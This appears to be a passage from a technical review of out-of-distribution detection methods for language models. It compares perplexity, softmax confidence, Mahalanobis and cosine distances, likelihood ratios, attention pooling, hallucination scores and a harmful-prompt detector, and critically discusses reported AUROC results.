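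In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) treat the perplexity of the output as the counterpart of negative confidence. They use the usual formula for perplexity, except that each token's probability also depends on the input.

Arora and colleagues used the perplexity of the input, which measures how unusual the text is. The perplexity of the output is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the words in its answer, which can happen even with an ordinary input. If a summary could equally well begin with "Councillors", "The" or "Local", each word gets a probability of about a third, even if the article is familiar. Output perplexity can also be low when the output is nonsense. Ren and colleagues found that a model trained to summarise BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

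### Recovering a classifier's confidence

If the task still has fixed labels, a developer can have the model write the label, then look up the probabilities it gave to the label words. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion weights. They used only the first token of each label name, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed labels that shared a first token. The highest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

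Suppose a model gives "posi" a probability of 0.30, "negative" 0.10, and the rest of the vocabulary 0.60. The highest label probability is 0.30. Dividing it by the total for both labels gives 0.75, as a two-label softmax would. The undivided probability also drops when the model assigns little probability to either label, so the two scores can rank inputs differently. Liu and colleagues' description fits the undivided probability.

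They tested frozen models, whose weights they left unchanged, and a 7B model that they fine-tuned to write the correct label. For SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the outliers came from other tasks. For the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, half the intents in each domain were ID and the other half were outliers. The cosine score uses the angle between representations. The values are AUROCs in percent:

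| ID data | Model | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7B, frozen | 90.5 | 36.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| | 65B, frozen | 77.6 | 54.4 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| | 7B, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7B, frozen | 44.1 | 57.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| | 65B, frozen | 61.6 | 50.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| | 7B, fine-tuned | 95.9 | 96.8 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Banking | 7B, frozen | 72.0 | 72.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
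| | 65B, frozen | 82.3 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| | 7B, fine-tuned | 93.6 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Travel | 7B, frozen | 58.4 | 63.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| | 65B, frozen | 73.9 | 75.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| | 7B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

Confidence is an unreliable outlier score in the frozen models, which often don't answer with a label name. After fine-tuning, it reaches at least 93.6% on all four datasets, though both distance scores still do better. In the frozen models, distance detects unrelated text almost perfectly, as Uppaal and colleagues found for the much smaller RoBERTa.

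Liu and colleagues conclude that detection of unseen intents improves with model size. But the trend is not smooth. On banking requests, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 89.6%, 90.5% and 89.5% for the three smaller models and 95.1% for the largest. Fine-tuning the 7B model helped at least as much as using a frozen model nine times its size.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. On SST-2, Liu and colleagues compared training the model to write the label with adding a separate classification layer. The distance scores degraded less in the model trained to write the label. This suggests that the damage Uppaal and colleagues saw in RoBERTa is avoidable, but the comparison covers only one ID dataset.

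### Whether evenly spread representations explain the result

Liu and colleagues credit the cosine score's success to isotropy, meaning that representations point in many directions instead of clustering in a narrow cone. They found that the average cosine between pairs of requests in CLINC150 was 0.9991 for RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2 degrees) and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B (about 62 degrees). LLaMA's representations are much more spread out, although a perfectly even spread would give an average near 0.

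A narrow cone of embeddings should affect Mahalanobis distance less than cosine distance, because Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction. Some of the results fit this explanation. With SST-2 as the in-distribution data, frozen RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 91.9% with cosine distance and 97.1% with Mahalanobis distance, while the two were about equal for LLaMA. But with 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, RoBERTa-large reached 99.8% with either score, so good detection doesn't require widely spread embeddings.

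Across the four frozen models and four datasets, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 comparisons and cosine in 5, so the paper's claim that cosine outperforms the other detectors is also too strong. Cosine has a clear advantage when examples are scarce. With a single in-distribution example per class, the fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 90.5% to 99.1% with cosine, while Mahalanobis distance stayed at 50% because one example isn't enough to estimate how much a class varies.

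### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A language model trained on ID text can't estimate how probable an input is among outliers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the base model, before fine-tuning, to estimate that probability. Their reasoning is that outliers are usually ordinary human language, which a base model has learned from a huge body of text. The score is

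score(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

The ratio of the base model's probability for a text to the fine-tuned model's is high when fine-tuning has lowered the text's probability or raised it only a little. The division also corrects for length. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each word of a 300-word newsgroup post a probability of 0.2, and each word of a 10-word film review 0.08. The post has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁰ and the review about 10⁻¹¹, so the post looks far more like an outlier even though it is the ID text. If the base model gives every word 0.1, the ratios are about 10⁻⁹⁰ for the post and 9 for the review, so the review correctly gets the higher outlier score.

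With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and SST-2 reviews as outliers, the probability from the base Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100%. Length may explain some of the ratio's success, because it is a product over all the words, which makes it more extreme for long posts. But IMDb reviews are also long, and with them as outliers the ratio's AUROC still rounded to 100%, compared with 75.5% for the probability.

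Unseen requests to an assistant are a harder test. The first two scores below use Llama 2 7B and no intent labels. The last column is a reproduction of the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which does use them. The values are AUROCs in percent:

| ID data | Probability, base model | Ratio | Method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

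The ratio improves on plain probability in every row, but on CLINC150 it is well behind the method that uses labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the dataset's 150 intents, which give that method much more information. A 13B model did no better on CLINC150, at 91.5%.

The main baseline is the plain probability, which is perplexity without the correction for length. The results don't include MSP, although one row cites Hendrycks and Gimpel. That row contains the values Uppaal and colleagues reported for Mahalanobis distance after ordinary fine-tuning.

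The ratio can also do worse than plain probability. With a 7B model fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, the ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 86.6%, against 96.0% for the probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words deliberately, so spam differs from the ordinary language that the base model is meant to represent. On Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 99.1% against 72.1%.

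For short questions, the team also scored the model's answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, did a needless calculation and answered "30". With mathematics problems as the ID data and SQuAD questions as outliers, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21%, and the ratio for the answer given the question had 74%. For a legal model, the ratio for the answer given the question had only 39%, while the ratio for the answer alone had 91%. A developer would need sample outliers to choose among these ratios.

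### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues studied outlier detection in summarisation and translation, two generative tasks with no labels and no short list of possible answers. They used a version of PEGASUS, a Google summarisation model, fine-tuned on BBC articles, and a transformer trained to translate English into French. Output perplexity had an AUROC of only 42% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the model tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles. The AUROC was higher on Reddit stories and dialogues, at 80% to 91%, and ranged from 34% to 66% on nine translation test sets.

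Their alternative averages the representations of all the tokens in either the input or the output, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the training texts. A relative version then subtracts the distance to general web text. Suppose a BBC article full of rare names is 1,300 from the BBC training texts and 1,450 from web text, while a recipe is 1,100 from the BBC texts and 1,000 from web text. The plain distance wrongly marks the article as the outlier, while the relative score correctly marks the recipe, which scores 100 to the article's −150.

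For text close to the training domain, Ren and colleagues propose selective generation, in which a system keeps the outputs likely to be good rather than refusing every unfamiliar article. They report that perplexity is a reasonable guide to quality on familiar text, but that combining it with the outlier score works much better on shifted text.

### Why averaging tokens can hide an outlier

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) object to the averaging step. Suppose every in-distribution text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an outlier has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

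AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it:

pooled(z_1, …, z_S) = Σ_s a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_r exp(β w·z_r).

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products w·z for the ID text are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the pooled text has a value of 1.93 along w. For the outlier, both products are 0, so its value is 0. The score sums the squared differences between a text's values and the corresponding ID values over many learned directions. When β is 0, every token has the same weight, and if there are also as many directions as the representation has dimensions, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance. Training leaves the language model unchanged and needs only ID texts, though it can also use outliers if any are available.

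Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment on four of the five outlier sources. The table combines AUROCs in percent from both studies:

| Study and score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, output perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Ren, Mahalanobis on output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Ren, relative Mahalanobis on output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
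| Hofmann, output perplexity | 41.7 | 52.9 | 82.6 | 77.9 |
| Hofmann, Mahalanobis on output | 62.7 | 87.4 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Hofmann, AP-OOD on output | 93.5 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Hofmann, AP-OOD on input | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

AP-OOD does much better than the baselines in its own paper. On input representations, 4.7% of outliers pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts, compared with 27.8% for the next-best method and 63.2% for perplexity. But the paper's Mahalanobis baseline on outputs is 32 points weaker on CNN and Daily Mail articles than in the earlier study by Ren and colleagues. They fitted it to human-written summaries, and the difference may arise because the AP-OOD paper used generated ones. Their plain Mahalanobis score on outputs averages 96.2% over the four sources, almost the same as AP-OOD's 96.4%. The evidence for attention pooling is stronger on inputs, where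 AP-OOD averages 98.9% and plain Mahalanobis distance averages 85.5% in the earlier study and 88.4% in the AP-OOD paper.

AP-OOD has only a small advantage over perplexity on translation. Applied to outputs, it had an average AUROC of 77.4%, against 72.3% for perplexity, and still missed 70.4% of outliers, against 77.1%. Hofmann and colleagues say perplexity does well here because a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries, so high perplexity is more likely to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

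That explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the disagreement with the earlier study, which used the same task and type of model. On film and television subtitles, perplexity had an AUROC of 36% in the first study and 91% in the second, while Mahalanobis distance on inputs had 90% and 87%. The two teams trained their translation models differently, and perplexity seems to be much more sensitive to this than distance. Neither study used MSP as a baseline in its text experiments. Hofmann and colleagues included it only in a test on machine sounds, where AP-OOD reduced the share of missed outliers from 36.4% to 22.4%.

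### Treating wrong answers as outliers

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) compare a language model that invents an answer to a classifier that labels an input from an unseen class. They treat each next-token prediction as a classification over the vocabulary, compute an outlier score at every step, and average the scores over the response.

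One of their two scores, fDBD, measures how far the model's representation z would have to move before another token became the most likely. If token c has the highest logit, the distance to an alternative k is approximately

distance(z, k) = (logit_c − logit_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖,

where w_c and w_k are the output weights of the two tokens. Suppose the logits for "84" and "74" are 12 and 9. If their weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the distance is 2, and if they are 3 apart, it is 1. The probabilities would be the same in both cases, so the score adds information about how easily the model's choice could flip. It then divides by the distance of z from the average training representation and takes the mean over many alternatives. The other score, NCI, measures how closely z points towards the weights of the most likely token.

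Both scores need the average training representation, which outsiders usually can't compute. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits are as equal as possible. For Llama 3.2 3B this point is zero, and with NCI it gave a higher AUROC (66.1%) than an average estimated from the benchmark's training questions (62.8%).

They tested common-sense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The AUROC, in percent, is for telling wrong answers from right ones. "Max P" is the paper's version of MSP, and the fDBD results use a number of alternatives chosen for each dataset:

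| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| | Max P | 66.0 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| | NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| | fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| | Max P | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| | NCI | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| | fDBD | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

fDBD beats perplexity by 3 to 11 points, but its lead over the best baseline in each column of the full comparison is only 1 to 5 points. AQuA has just 254 questions, so a gap of 3 or 4 points there is weak evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, NCI reached 68.2%, against 63.8% for perplexity and 60.6% for Max P. The paper adds that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

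The Max P results for Qwen are surprising because perplexity does clearly better than guessing on all three datasets. The model always chose the most likely token in these tests, so both scores start from the same probabilities and can differ only in how they combine them. This suggests that this version of Max P loses the information when it combines the probabilities.

These experiments measure error detection, despite the comparison with outliers. Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as any incorrect response, and the test does not identify which questions were unfamiliar. A model can make an arithmetic error on an ordinary problem. The results show that methods built to detect outliers can also rank answers by correctness, but they do not show that the wrong answers came from unfamiliar inputs.

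### Treating unsafe prompts as outliers

*Trust The Typical* applies outlier detection to safety. Its method, T3, learns what harmless prompts look like and flags prompts that differ from them, so it needs no harmful examples. Its reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions for assistants.

T3 uses three separate embedding models to turn each prompt into vectors. For each model, it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. Two measures record whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside. For two more, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by its neighbours among the prompts under test, and records whether it contains any safe reference prompts and how many. A one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of the 12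 measures. Since half of them depend on the other prompts under test, the same prompt could get different scores in different batches.

The table gives the AUROC and then FAR95, with harmful text as the outliers. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer, and DuoGuard is a classifier trained to recognise harmful text:

| Harmful text | T3 | Perspective API | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4, 2.0 | 92.1, 51.7 | 82.7, 75.2 |
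| Davidson | 99.1, 3.5 | 97.9, 10.7 | 89.5, 61.7 |
| Civil Comments | 96.8, 17.2 | 97.1, 14.1 | 87.9, 67.4 |
| AdvBench | 95.8, 17.3 | 79.0, 95.6 | 82.4, 93.3 |
| BeaverTails | 60.8, 87.6 | 79.2, 84.3 | 85.3, 80.6 |
| XSTest | 58.0, 87.6 | 79.3, 73.8 | 84.2, 78.1 |

The paper's headline 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval is relative to DuoGuard. The reduction is about 26-fold relative to Perspective API, and about threefold on the Davidson data. Perspective API is slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments, and T3 is much worse than both DuoGuard and Perspective API on BeaverTails and XSTest.

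The main comparison includes neither MSP nor perplexity. The method most similar to MSP is a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, that applies a softmax to the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". Using this probability instead of the verdict raised Llama Guard's AUROC on OffensEval from 60.3% to 82.2%, still far below T3's.

T3's best results may come largely from differences in source. The safe test prompts are instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and the Davidson data consist of tweets. A detector that flagged every tweet, friendly or hateful, would do very well on this comparison. The same doubt applies to T3's stable results across languages, because the reference prompts are in English and a detector could flag any text in another language. Scoring harmless tweets and harmless prompts in each language would show whether T3 detects harmful content or only differences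 in source and language.

T3 was also tested on OR-Bench, which measures false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. T3's FAR95 was 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard. Another test used pairs of assistant responses, one that people had chosen and one that they had rejected, often with only small differences in wording. No method did much better than guessing on this test. According to the paper, this is because many of the chosen responses also contain profanity, so T3 depends on careful selection of the safe examples.

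### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

Most of these results come from models with at most 13 billion weights, and the largest, LLaMA 65B, dates from 2023. The jump in detection at 65B is too little evidence to predict how well larger models with different training would detect outliers. The frozen LLaMA models also hadn't been post-trained as assistants, which can change both probabilities and representations.

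A closed model may not provide the measurements that outlier scores need. Mahalanobis distance, AP-OOD, NCI and fDBD need internal representations, and the last two also need the output weights. The likelihood ratio needs the probability of the input under both the fine-tuned model and its base. A developer who receives only the written answer cannot compute even perplexity. T3 avoids this problem by using separate embedding models, but its score shows only how a prompt compares with the reference prompts, not whether the closed model can handle it.

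Better access to a model's outputs would not solve the problem of secret training data. Hofmann and colleagues add that a large language model's training data are so broad that outliers are hard to find, and that its several training phases make it unclear which distribution counts as ID. A good AUROC for a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles shows that a score can separate those articles from other text, but not whether it would detect text that is unfamiliar to the model as a whole.
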